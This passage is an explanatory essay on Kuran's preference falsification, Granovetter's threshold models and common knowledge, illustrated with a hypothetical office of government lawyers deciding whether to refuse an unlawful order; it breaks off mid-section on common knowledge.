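# Preference falsification and the spread of refusal among government officials

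## What preference falsification is, and why officials practise it

Preference falsification means expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 and used it to explain why unpopular governments and policies can look secure for years and then lose their support within weeks. The theory applies readily to government officials, who work under orders and whose superiors control their careers. An order that many of them think is wrong can pass through an office without anyone objecting aloud. Whether one official's refusal would lead others to object openly depends on what kept them quiet, and so does the newer question of whether an AI system's refusal could have the same effect.

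Suppose a government agency is ordered to withhold grants that, on a plain reading of the statute, it must pay before the end of the month. The general counsel reads the order to the nine lawyers in the office, mentions that the head of the agency wants a supporting memorandum by Thursday, and asks whether anyone sees a difficulty. Six of the nine think the order is unlawful, but none of them says so. One glances at the deputy, who is writing something down, and keeps quiet. Another waits for the colleague who knows the statute best, who is also silent. The memorandum goes out on Thursday, and each of the six assumes that the others saw no difficulty.

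### Private and public preferences

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defines a person's private preference as the position he would take in a secret ballot, and his public preference as the one he conveys to others. Preference falsification is conveying a preference that differs from the private one. Kuran's later book, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), defines the private preference in nearly the same way, as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted on Econlib). In a secret ballot, six of the nine lawyers would have written "unlawful", but none of them objected at the meeting.

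The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reviewed Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* in *The New Republic*, complains that the book's use of "preference" lumps together beliefs about facts, considered judgements, drives and emotional reactions such as shame. The agency's lawyers have at least a belief about what the statute requires and a wish that the agency would follow it. Hiding the belief, which Kuran calls knowledge falsification, takes more work than hiding the wish, because the lawyer who drafts the memorandum has to supply arguments she does not accept. The next lawyer to open the file then finds a legal argument and no sign that its writer disbelieved it.

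Conduct is therefore poor evidence of what someone wants. *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 1990) gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His joining shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may only think it dangerous to stay out. The six lawyers' compliance likewise shows only that they preferred complying to the alternatives they thought they had. An official who joins a popular refusal late may be falsifying in the opposite direction, refusing while privately preferring to comply.

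### Three payoffs

In Kuran's book, people choose their public preferences by weighing three payoffs, called intrinsic, reputational and expressive utility. Ross and Wang (2025) explain the differences in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome itself, regardless of what anyone thinks of the person's opinions. If a country turns against disposable plastics, for example, investors in other packaging profit even if they never said anything about plastics. Reputational utility is the net reward from other people's reactions to the preference a person shows. Expressive utility is what a person gains by showing her true preference, given that she would rather be sincere. For one of the six lawyers, the intrinsic payoff is that the grants go out. The reputational payoff is her standing with the general counsel, her next promotion and her colleagues'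 good opinion. The expressive payoff, if she is sincere, is not having to remember herself as someone who stared at the table.

The 1989 paper puts the choice into a short formula. Let x be the private preference and y the public one, each on a scale from 0 (with the government) to 1 (with the opposition). The person picks the y that makes

R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

as large as possible. R is the reputational payoff. N is the payoff from being true to oneself, which Kuran there calls integrity, and it rises as the gap between x and y shrinks. Falsification therefore costs more the further the public position lies from the private one. R depends on company: the more people stand publicly on one side, the more that side can give its supporters, partly in comradeship and a sense of importance. Someone who sides with neither camp gets no reputational payoff at all, which Kuran admits is an extreme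 simplification.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. Let 0 now mean support for the order and 1 open opposition to it, and let integrity be worth at most ten points. An official who goes along with the order earns twelve reputational points if nobody objects and nine if three colleagues do. An official who opposes it earns two reputational points if alone and five if three colleagues also object.

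| | Goes along | Opposes openly | Takes neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer at 0.9, nobody else opposing | 1 + 12 = 13 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 10 |
| Lawyer at 0.9, three colleagues opposing | 1 + 9 = 10 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 10 |
| Lawyer at 0.6, nobody else opposing | 4 + 12 = 16 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 10 |
| Lawyer at 0.6, three colleagues opposing | 4 + 9 = 13 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 10 |

Both lawyers would vote against the order in secret, and both go along when they expect to be alone in opposing it. If three others openly oppose the order, the lawyer with the stronger conviction joins them, while the other still goes along. An earlier theory of revolution by the economist Gordon Tullock gives integrity no role and assumes that everybody changes sides as soon as it benefits them. Kuran disagrees, pointing out that some of the Shah of Iran's supporters held out even after his fall, at great risk to themselves.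 Among officials with the same salary and pension at stake, differences in integrity help to explain why some speak out and others do not.

Kuran's formula has no term for the outcome because one person in a nation has a negligible influence on who governs, so a sensible person takes the result as given. That reasoning is weaker in a small group. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, objects that people in small groups know their speeches and votes may well decide the matter. Suppose the lawyer at 0.9 would value stopping the order at twenty points. Opposing it alone leaves her two points worse off, so any chance above one in ten that her objection stops the order is enough to make her speak. Among nine lawyers the chance could easily be higher than that. It could also be close to zero if the general counsel can hand the memorandum to somebody else, which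 is what officials claim when they make the familiar excuse that someone else would have signed it.

Rasmusen adds that the hope of influencing a decision can lead people to conceal how extreme their views are. An official may withhold an objection today so that she can help settle the details next week. This is preference falsification if she hides her view under social pressure, because colleagues would exclude her for it, but it is only a tactic if she thinks a milder argument will persuade more people.

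### Silence, duty, persuasion and mistaken beliefs about colleagues

Silence can look like preference falsification without being it. Suppose a tenth lawyer, on leave that day, reads the minutes and keeps her doubts to herself. She withholds information, but nobody counts her as a supporter of the order. Kuran reserves the term falsification for a performance that projects a false preference. The distinction is harder to draw in the meeting, because the general counsel asked for objections and everyone understood that saying nothing meant having none. Lawyers in the room who hid their objections by staying silent were therefore projecting a false preference.

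An official who sincerely believes she has a duty to obey is not falsifying her preferences. The oldest of the nine thinks the order is unlawful and will say so to anyone who asks, but she also believes that once the general counsel has decided, a subordinate should carry out the decision and leave the rest to the courts. She would say yes in a secret ballot on whether she ought to help with the memorandum. Her private and public preferences match, so she has no hidden wish to refuse that support from colleagues could bring out.

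A third lawyer thought the order was unlawful until the deputy cited a clause she had overlooked. This is persuasion, an informational influence, because she treated what a colleague said as evidence of what is right. Rasmusen compares it to a supper party in a Korean restaurant letting one person choose the dishes because the others trust his judgement. They want a good meal and do not need his approval. Reputational pressure, by contrast, changes what people show without changing what they think.

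Sunstein, in The New Republic, describes Kuran's argument that holding a view others find offensive or stupid is distressing, so dissenters may in time bring their private preferences into line with perceived opinion. Ross and Wang note that the conflict between expressive and reputational utility then disappears, and the status quo no longer rests on falsification. A government lawyer who has spent ten years writing memoranda he privately disagreed with may have no objection left that a braver colleague's example could encourage him to voice.

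Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group privately reject a view and wrongly believe that most others accept it. Scholars disagree about who named it. Ross and Wang credit Katz and colleagues in 1931, while Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) credits Richard Schanck in 1932 and traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport's "impression of universality" of 1924. Unlike falsification, which is something a person does, pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about other people. The lawyer who went home sure that she was the only doubter had made this mistake.

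Hiding one's own doubts and misjudging what others think often reinforce each other. When six people hide their doubts, each gets false evidence about what the other five think. Kuran argues that East Europeans before 1989 misled everyone in this way, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. A general counsel whose lawyers hide their doubts may likewise sincerely tell superiors that the lawyers raised no concerns. But either can occur alone. In an office where everybody grumbles over lunch, the staff know exactly what their colleagues think and still keep quiet in front of a vindictive director. In another office, nobody is afraid, but each person assumes that the others must have seen a legal opinion that settles the question.

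Ross and Wang distinguish preference falsification from pluralistic ignorance by the beliefs each rests on. Falsification rests mainly on beliefs about what others will reward or punish, and it tends to collapse fast once those beliefs change. Pluralistic ignorance, in the older literature, rests on beliefs about what others do, and it fades slowly. Ross and Wang's standard case is American college students, who overestimate how much their fellow students binge drink, and whose drinking has declined gradually as their estimates have improved. An anonymous poll of the nine lawyers would quickly end their ignorance of one another's views, but it would do less about their fear of the general counsel. Even an accurate count may not bring quick change. *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) describes a game designed to set people's own preferences against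 a wish to conform, in which players in a new majority were slow to act on the view they shared.

A private preference is not necessarily better than the public one. In The New Republic, Sunstein criticizes Kuran for treating private preferences as true and public ones as false, since what people will defend in public is sometimes what they think is right on reflection. Suppose one of the nine privately wants the grants stopped for party reasons. She says that the statute requires payment, but only because her colleagues would despise a lawyer who bent a statute for her party. She is by definition falsifying her preference, and the public is better off because she does.

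### What is peculiar to officials

Kuran wrote about citizens, who are rewarded and punished largely by neighbours and fellow partisans. In an agency, superiors control most of the rewards. The general counsel writes the evaluations, assigns the interesting work and recommends promotions, while colleagues can offer little more than sympathy. Three open opponents may therefore improve a fourth lawyer's prospects by less than the table above shows, unless they are so many or so senior that the office cannot run without them. Kuran allows for unequal influence by giving each person a weight. A lieutenant in the capital, for example, counts for more than a peasant in an isolated region. By the same logic, the deputy's objection would have counted as much as several from the junior staff.

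Fear of the boss only partly explains preference falsification. The Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak for *Doctor Zhivago*, although its members widely admired both the man and the novel. Sunstein reports in The New Republic that, according to Kuran, the state's resources were often far too limited for terror to explain such conduct, and people's beliefs about what others thought, or thought normal, explained much of it.

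Superiors have even more power over careers in national security posts. An official who loses her security clearance usually cannot do her job, or any similar job elsewhere. The United States Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board hearing federal employees' appeals may not review the merits of decisions to deny or revoke clearances. An official who suspects that her agency revoked her clearance in reprisal therefore has much less recourse than one dismissed for poor work.

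The oath of office can discourage officials from falsifying their preferences, at least in the United States. Federal civilian officials and military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution and to faithfully discharge the duties of their office. Unlike enlisted soldiers, who promise to obey orders within the limits of regulations and military law, they do not promise to obey a superior. In Kuran's terms, the oath raises the integrity cost of going along with an order that an official thinks is unconstitutional. It can also raise the cost of refusing, if the official reads "faithfully discharge the duties" as a promise to do the work elected leaders assign.

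Officials must obey lawful orders and must not carry out clearly unlawful ones, but it can be hard to tell which orders are clearly unlawful. American military rules let a court-martial infer that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as a command to commit a crime, so a subordinate who disobeys any other order risks punishment. A federal statute protects most civilian employees from reprisal for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. An official who misreads the law risks losing that protection, and she has to decide before a court has ruled.

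Lawyers also have a professional rule that makes it easier to stay silent. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a subordinate lawyer commits no breach by following a supervisor's reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty. The rule is sensible, since an office cannot reopen every close question, but it lets each of the six tell herself that the question was arguable and that the general counsel resolved it.

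Secrecy rules keep officials from learning how many others share their doubts. People who handle classified material may discuss it only with those who hold the right clearance and need the information for their work, and government lawyers also owe their client confidentiality. A lawyer with doubts about a classified programme cannot ask a friend in another department whether the lawyers there had doubts too. But secrecy can encourage candour. Sunstein, in The New Republic, recalls that Madison closed the Constitutional Convention so that delegates could say what they thought without worrying about the public's reaction. That kind of secrecy protects people from the reactions of outsiders, so it did not help the nine lawyers, who had to worry about the person at the head of the table.

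### Refusing, objecting and complying

Newspapers tend to treat the different things an official can do when she disagrees with an order as the same. Strictly, she refuses only if she openly declines to carry it out. If she states her objection and then does the work, she has complied. If she leaves the file for three weeks, pleading other business, she has worked slowly. This may delay the order longer than a refusal would, but it doesn't show her colleagues that she disagrees. If she resigns and cites family reasons, she has not refused either, since nobody can see what she declined to do.

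German civil-service law requires an official who doubts that an order is lawful to tell her superior without delay. If the superior upholds the order, she must take her doubts one level higher. If the higher superior confirms it, she must carry it out, but she is no longer personally responsible for its lawfulness. The exceptions are orders that would violate human dignity or that she can recognise as requiring a punishable act. An official under such a rule keeps much of her integrity payoff with only a modest loss of reputation. Kuran's assumption that a middle position earns nothing suits a political party that punishes free-thinkers, but it fits this kind of office badly. Formal channels for objection could lead officials towards refusal or away from it. Colleagues may learn from a recorded objection that others share their doubts, but objecting may also satisfy the conscience of the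 person who would otherwise have refused first.

An official's threshold is the number or share of colleagues who must already be refusing before she will refuse. If opposing the order in the table means refusing to work on it, the lawyer at 0.9 has a threshold of three or fewer, and the lawyer at 0.6 has a threshold of more than three. A refusal cascade occurs when one refusal meets a second official's threshold, those two refusals meet a third official's, and so on, leading people to refuse who would not have done so alone.

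A threshold concerns what an official believes about her colleagues, so it matters how she learns of their refusals and whether they know she has learned. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each of the six lawyers had gone separately to the general counsel that afternoon and said the order was unlawful, the general counsel would have known of six objections, but each lawyer would still have believed she was the only objector. If the colleague who knew the statute best had instead said at the table, "I don't think we can do this," all nine would have heard it, and each would have seen the others hear it.

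## Thresholds: how one refusal can lead to many

If the colleague who knew the statute best had spoken up, some of the others might have followed her. The number would have depended on everyone's threshold, because a lawyer willing to be the fourth to refuse stays quiet until three others have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how to derive a group's behaviour from its members' thresholds. Kuran later combined thresholds with preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone.

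### A crowd of a hundred

Granovetter considers choices between two options where each person's gains and losses depend on how many others choose each one. He writes mostly about riots, where the police are less likely to catch any one rioter as the crowd grows. He also applies the model to strikes, and expects untenured teachers to wait for more colleagues to walk out than tenured teachers would. Officials on probation would probably also wait for more colleagues to refuse than permanent staff would.

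Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the share of the group that must join before that person thinks the benefits of joining exceed the costs. He calls people who would act alone instigators and gives them a threshold of zero, while people who would never act have a threshold of 100 per cent. People can have the same threshold for different reasons. One lawyer may need three others to refuse first because she is timid, although she is certain that the order is unlawful, while another may need three because he is brave but only half convinced.

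In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are milling about in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, their two examples bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2 and the other 99 people stay the same, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case, and in the second a deranged troublemaker whom solid citizens stood and watched.

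The rule behind both cases is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of thresholds. Let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. The people who will have joined one period later are exactly those whose thresholds r(t) has reached, so

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the numbers stop changing at an equilibrium, where F(r) = r. In the original crowd F(0) is 0.01, F(0.01) is 0.02, F(0.02) is 0.03, and the share climbs by a hundredth each period until it reaches 1. In the altered crowd F(0) is 0.01 and F(0.01) is still 0.01, so the process stops there.

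Granovetter found that a small change in thresholds can have a large effect even when the thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). He modeled 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25. When the thresholds cluster tightly around the average, hardly anyone is willing to start, and the riot stays small. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached roughly 12.2. He could find no sociological reason for a jump at that point; it comes entirely from the way the thresholds add up. Similarly, if the head of an agency learned from an honest survey that the average employee would refuse an order once a quarter of the staff had done so, she still could not tell whether to expect about 6% of the staff to refuse or almost all of them.

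### Ten lawyers

In a hypothetical office of ten lawyers, each must decide whether to work on a memorandum supporting an order, and everybody can see who has refused. Their thresholds, now counted in colleagues, run from 0 to 9. On Monday the lawyer with threshold 0 tells the general counsel in front of everyone that she won't work on it. The lawyer with threshold 1 refuses on Tuesday, the lawyer with threshold 2 on Wednesday, and by Friday of the following week all ten have refused.

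If the lawyer with threshold 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the same woman refuses on Monday, but nobody joins her on Tuesday. Two lawyers would each join her if one other person did, but neither will go first. All nine of her colleagues write the memorandum, and the general counsel concludes that the resistance is limited to her.

Other small changes to the office also have effects out of proportion to their size.

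| The ten-lawyer office | Thresholds | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Threshold 1 becomes 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Threshold 5 becomes 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| The instigator is on leave | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| Threshold 1 becomes 2, but the lawyer with threshold 9 is retiring and refuses anyway | 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

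A general counsel who knew the thresholds could prevent every refusal in the original office by sending one lawyer to a conference. The whole office could also end up refusing because one lawyer in his last week, with nothing left to fear and no great objection to the order, refused in order to make a point.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state that a cascade reaches everybody only if, for every number L from zero up to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. The cascade stops at the first L for which this is false. A group can fail the condition even if its members are eager. If all ten lawyers had a threshold of 1, nobody would refuse, because each would be waiting for someone else to go first.

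Chance alone can produce such gaps. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 gathered at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent was equally common, about 37 per cent of the crowds would contain no instigator and another 14 per cent would stop at a single rioter. The same arithmetic applies to an agency that fills ten-lawyer offices at random from a large pool in which thresholds from 0 to 9 are equally common. About 35 per cent of the offices would have no instigator, about 13 per cent would stop at one refusal, and only about 24 per cent would end with all ten refusing. If the agency sent the same order to all its offices, everyone would comply in some and everyone would refuse in others. Anyone comparing them might then look for a difference in management or politics that might not exist.

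### Where thresholds come from

Granovetter takes thresholds as given. Kuran derives them from a person's private preference and the treatment she expects for showing it. The invented payoffs for the lawyers at 0.9 and 0.6 show how this works. Let x again be the private preference, and let n be the number of colleagues already refusing. With those payoffs, going along is worth 10(1 − x) + 12 − n points and refusing is worth 10x + 2 + n. Refusing is at least as good when

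n ≥ 10(1 − x)

and if ties go to refusing, the right-hand side is the lawyer's threshold. It is 0 for a lawyer at 1.0, 1 for the lawyer at 0.9 and 4 for the lawyer at 0.6. An office with private preferences of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 therefore has thresholds from 0 to 9, and all ten refuse.

If the lawyer at 0.9 were slightly less sure of her reading of the statute, with a private preference of 0.8, her threshold would be 2 and only one official would refuse. The average private preference would fall from 0.55 to 0.54, a difference too small for a staff survey to detect.

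A change in expected punishment can have the same effect even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the lawyer is back at 0.9, but the general counsel treats open refusal a little more harshly, so that refusing is worth one point less to everybody. Every threshold then goes up by one. The lawyer at 1.0 is as certain as ever that the order is unlawful, but she will now refuse only after someone else has, and nobody does. So two offices with identical private opinions could end up with ten refusals in one and none in the other.

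For simplicity, Kuran assumes that everyone faces the same rewards and punishments and cares equally about integrity, so only private conviction separates early joiners from late ones. Real officials differ in all these respects. A lawyer two years from her pension has more to lose than one with an offer from a private firm. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran notes that people with high thresholds may also be more vulnerable to social pressure. The eighth official to refuse may therefore have disliked the order only mildly, or may have hated it but been easily frightened.

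### Revolutions nobody expected

In Kuran's model, people respond to how much opposition they expect, whereas in Granovetter's they respond to how many others have already acted. Expectations can therefore change before anyone has done anything. In the ten-lawyer office with no lawyer at threshold 1, one refusal is an equilibrium, but so is ten, because all ten would refuse if each expected the others to. If a rumour, even a false one, convinced the staff that two colleagues were refusing, the two lawyers with threshold 2 would join, and the rest would follow.

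Kuran calls his measure of how close a society is to such a jump its revolutionary potential. He takes the size of the jump in open opposition that could occur, subtracts the rise in expected opposition needed to start it, and divides by the largest jump possible. Suppose that nobody opposes the government openly, that everyone would do so if they expected more than 20 per cent to, and that smaller expectations die away. The potential is then 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. In a second country, where expectations have to pass 50 per cent and opposition would then settle at 80 per cent, it is 0.3. Both countries look equally calm to an observer. In another of his examples, a fifth of the population privately supports the opposition completely, but nobody opposes the government openly because even these people would lose too much by going first.

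This is how he explains the failure to foresee the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. As late as December 1978, aides to the Ayatollah Khomeini, the Shah's chief opponent, were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out in April. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" in the capital, "but nothing serious".

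Several of Kuran's examples concern people in government service. Some high-ranking Iranian bureaucrats thought the Shah's lavish celebration of 2,500 years of monarchy was a disgrace, but said so only to family and close friends. As the opposition grew, more government workers went on strike, and Kuran thinks a major reason was fear of what the winners would do to loyalists. In Petrograd, the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were away at the front. Their replacements were mostly new recruits who were worse trained and closer to the mood of the city. When they met the crowds, their units fell apart, which nobody, including Lenin, had predicted.

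Kuran argues that the governments of France and Iran helped to start their revolutions by easing repression. The Shah, hoping to forestall criticism from President Carter, gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians who came before military courts. Alexis de Tocqueville had observed of the French monarchy that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform. The same effect can occur among the lawyers. In the office that stopped at one refusal, a more lenient general counsel could make refusing worth two points more to everybody. The two lawyers with threshold 2 would then have threshold 1, and the whole office would refuse.

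After a revolution, the outcome looks inevitable. Historians notice the strikes and grievances that pointed towards it and overlook evidence that pointed the other way. Kuran cites experiments in which people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was. Participants in the revolution also rewrite their own pasts, because once the new side has won, it is prudent to claim to have lost faith in the old order years ago. For the same reason, officials' accounts of their private doubts are weak evidence if they gave them only after a policy had collapsed.

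These cases are limited as evidence for the theory because Kuran chose only revolutions that nobody anticipated. He leaves out governments that survived even though their subjects hid just as much discontent, so the cases cannot show how often hidden discontent leads to a cascade.

### Whom officials watch

Real officials pay most attention to the colleagues they know, whereas the model so far assumes that everybody sees everybody else. Granovetter gives the example of a man with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined a riot. If he gives everyone equal weight, he stays out. But suppose he knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of these friends have joined, and he counts each friend as two strangers. He then sees, in effect, 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins.

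Friendship can therefore carry a cascade past a gap, but it doesn't do so often. Granovetter's team simulated many patterns of friendship in the crowd that otherwise stops at one rioter, and the number of rioters seldom rose above five or ten. In the crowd where all 100 would otherwise have rioted, the most common result for most of the patterns they tried was a single rioter. A full cascade requires each person who joins to prompt the next, and friendships can also prevent this.

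If the ten lawyers work on two floors and nobody knows what happens on the other floor, the number of refusals depends on who works where. If the third floor has the lawyers with thresholds 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the fourth has those with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the instigator refuses and nobody joins her, because the one person who would have done so is upstairs. If the five lawyers with the lowest thresholds share the third floor, all five refuse, while the fourth floor keeps working on the memorandum. When one of the other lawyers cannot see her colleagues, the lower her threshold is, the fewer refusals there are. Isolating the lawyer with threshold 1 leaves one refusal, while isolating the lawyer with threshold 9 leaves nine.

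Political scientists have built a computer simulation of Kuran's theory. They gave each simulated citizen a "zone of knowledge", the part of the population whose behaviour he could observe, and varied its size. Cascades were rare but sweeping, which is the pattern Kuran set out to explain. The chance of a cascade depended considerably more on how much of the population the early followers could see than on the influence of the people who moved first. The modellers had to add details that Kuran had left open, and a simulation can only show what its assumptions imply. Still, the result suggests that whether a refusal spreads may depend less on the first refuser's courage than on whether the second and third people know about it.

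People also act out of character, which the simple model rules out. Macy and Evtushenko gave each simulated person a small chance, about 3 per cent on average, of acting against his threshold. They used crowds of 100 with normally distributed thresholds, at the spread where Granovetter found that participation jumped. When everyone obeyed his threshold exactly, about a quarter of the crowds ended with nearly everyone taking part. With the small errors, every crowd eventually did, because someone joined before his threshold was reached and closed the gap that had held the others back.

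In Macy and Evtushenko's simulated groups of ten, by contrast, outcomes stayed almost as unpredictable with random errors as without them, because a small group has wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might bridge them by mistake. One missing person therefore matters most in a group like a single office. The simulated people could also drop out again without penalty, whereas an official who refuses on impulse can hardly take it back. So random refusals are probably rarer among officials than in the simulation, which weakens any inference from the simulated groups of 100 to a large department.

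### Leaders, organisations and safety in numbers

The writer Tom Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that models of this type treat a society as a network of individuals and give little weight to organisations, institutions and shared identity. He says this is because these things are hard to express in the model, not because anyone has shown them to be unimportant.

The charge is only partly fair to Kuran, who devotes a section to leaders. An opposition leader can publicise hidden discontent, so that people expect more others to join. He can also change what people privately want, and make it more rewarding to join or more dangerous to stay out. Khomeini did all of this. He told his followers that the Shah's soldiers were their brothers and made every effort to stop the demonstrators from firing on the troops. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno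 de Mesquita, 2010) formally models a leader's influence over beliefs. In the model, a revolutionary vanguard uses violence to make the public think that hostility to the government is widespread. This model, too, has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not.

Organisations are harder to fit into the threshold model. A union can hold a ballot and call all its members out on strike on the same day, so nobody has to go first. We could describe this as a drop in everyone's threshold, but that does not explain why the members trust the union to keep its word. Government offices are themselves organisations, and the people at the top can change the thresholds by moving staff around, which no one in Granovetter's square could do.

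Slee also doubts Kuran's assumption that an opponent's chance of persecution falls as the opposition grows. He argues that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, because a government can ignore a small protest but not a large one. People may join large protests because large protests matter more. Granovetter had allowed for the possibility that danger grows with the crowd. His simple model requires that each person's net benefit from joining turn from negative to positive at most once as the numbers grow. But he mentions cautious people who might join a riot once half the crowd had joined and leave once more than 90 per cent had, for fear of official reprisals. With such people in the group, the numbers may swing back and forth and never settle.

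Among officials, refusing could become either safer or more dangerous as more people refuse. A minister can easily reassign one official who refuses, but if ten refuse, there may be nobody left who can write the memorandum. On the other hand, a minister who would overlook one scrupulous lawyer may regard ten as a mutiny. The example of the ten-lawyer office follows Kuran's assumption that refusing becomes safer as more people refuse, and the chain of refusals breaks down where that assumption is wrong.

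### What could count against the theory

Slee's most serious complaint is that nobody can identify preference falsification until it is over, because before an uprising, a nation hiding its discontent looks just like a contented one. He argues that the idea therefore explains nothing and tempts writers to read their own opinions into other people's silence. He thinks Kuran does this in presenting American support for affirmative action as largely insincere.

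Thresholds have the same weakness, because some set of them will fit any sequence of refusals. If a lawyer was the fourth to refuse, one can say that her threshold was 3. Granovetter himself calls this way of measuring thresholds tautological. He adds that they depend on the situation, so a person's threshold may differ from one riot to the next. An office's response over the grants is therefore an uncertain guide to how it will respond to a deportation order.

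Kuran replies that we should expect surprise. If people conceal their preferences and small differences decide the outcome, no observer can have the information needed for a forecast, and in *Now out of Never* he predicts that revolutions will inevitably continue to surprise the world. This explains well why forecasts fail, but surprise is a poor test of the theory because it could also occur if nobody had hidden anything. If all ten lawyers thought the order lawful until a newspaper printed the legal opinion against it, and then all refused, the general counsel would be just as surprised.

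Kuran was once more optimistic about predicting revolutions. In 1989 he reported that the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, was developing ways to track private preferences and the pressures that keep them hidden. He thought it might soon be possible to measure revolutionary potential in advance, but warned that publishing the result could start a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one. If such polls made revolutions predictable, they would refute the claim that surprise is inevitable and strongly support the rest of the theory.

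Slee also overstates the difficulty of finding out beforehand, since a government, at least, can ask. *Now out of Never* cites the official Czechoslovak bulletin on public opinion. Every issue carried a reminder to the pollsters that it was not for the public, or even for their friends and acquaintances. An agency could hold a secret ballot of its lawyers far more easily than a dictatorship could poll its subjects. If the ballot showed that hardly anyone objected to an order, but most of the office refused it a month later, hidden opposition did not cause the refusals. The lawyers might have been persuaded, or might have feared the colleagues who had already refused.

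Granovetter describes a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier that tried to predict a cascade from thresholds. It concerned the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages rather than refusals. Dozier used 18 of the villages to work out how a woman's circumstances related to her place in the order in which women adopted family planning. He used that relation to estimate thresholds in the other five villages, then ran the model to predict adoption there. Where he could explain less than half the variation in thresholds, the model predicted worse than ordinary statistical methods that ignore thresholds. Above half, it predicted far better than those methods, and many of its predictions were close to exact. Granovetter advises caution because some of the facts Dozier relied on could not have been known before the adoptions took place. Even so, the poor predictions below half show that the test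 could count against the model.

Granovetter also notes that the model would be useless if almost everyone would either act alone or never act, because other people's actions would then make no difference. When it starts to rain, for example, people put up their umbrellas at the same time because they are all getting wet, and hardly anyone is copying anyone else. If officials' refusals were like this, there would be no cascade to explain. One could check by comparing officials who learned of a colleague's refusal with similar officials who did not.

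Kuran's version has other implications that evidence could contradict. Among officials who face the same punishment, those who objected most strongly in a secret ballot should be the first to refuse. If the punishment becomes milder and opinions stay the same, refusals should not become rarer. Suppose also that a secret ballot showed that nearly everyone in an office opposed an order, the staff knew the result, and several colleagues had refused openly without suffering for it. If nobody else joined them, preference falsification would be a bad explanation of the others' compliance. The others might simply have thought, like the oldest of the nine lawyers, that it was their duty to obey.

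## Common knowledge: what a visible objection adds to private doubt

In the ten-lawyer office everybody could see who had refused, so a lawyer who was waiting for three colleagues to refuse knew when the third had done so. Before anyone refuses, each official has to guess what the others would do, while they are guessing about her. An objection can end some or all of this guessing, depending on whether the people who hear it know who else has heard it.

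### Two officials who would each refuse if the other did

Helen and Martin work in the same ministry, and the minister has ordered them to do something each thinks is unlawful. If both refuse, the minister drops the order and each gains one point. If only one refuses, the minister gives the work to the other, and the one who refused loses three points. An official who complies gets zero points whatever the other does. If p is the chance that Martin will refuse, refusing gives Helen an average of p − 3(1 − p) points, which is below zero unless p is at least three quarters. Martin is in the same position.

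A friend tells Helen in confidence that Martin thinks the order is unlawful. For all she knows, Martin believes that she is content with it. If so, he expects to be alone and will comply, so she had better comply too. The friend then tells Martin, also in confidence, that Helen thinks the order is unlawful. Each now knows the other's view, but Helen doesn't know that Martin knows hers, so her reasoning is the same as before. If the friend admits to Helen that he has spoken to Martin, she knows that Martin knows. But Martin is unaware of this conversation, so he expects her to reason as she did before and comply. Helen can work this out, and she complies again. Further private conversations of this kind would not change the outcome.

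The situation changes if Helen tells Martin to his face, "I'd refuse this if you would," and he says the same. Each has heard the other and seen the other listening. This common knowledge makes it reasonable for them to refuse together, but they may still both comply, because complying is the sensible choice if each expects the other to back down.

The friend created what philosophers call mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone in a group knows something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) with the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, and lists the economist Robert Aumann (1976) among those who defined it independently. An archived version of the entry gives the example of students who each arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late. The lateness is mutual knowledge, but this implies nothing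 about what the students think the others know.

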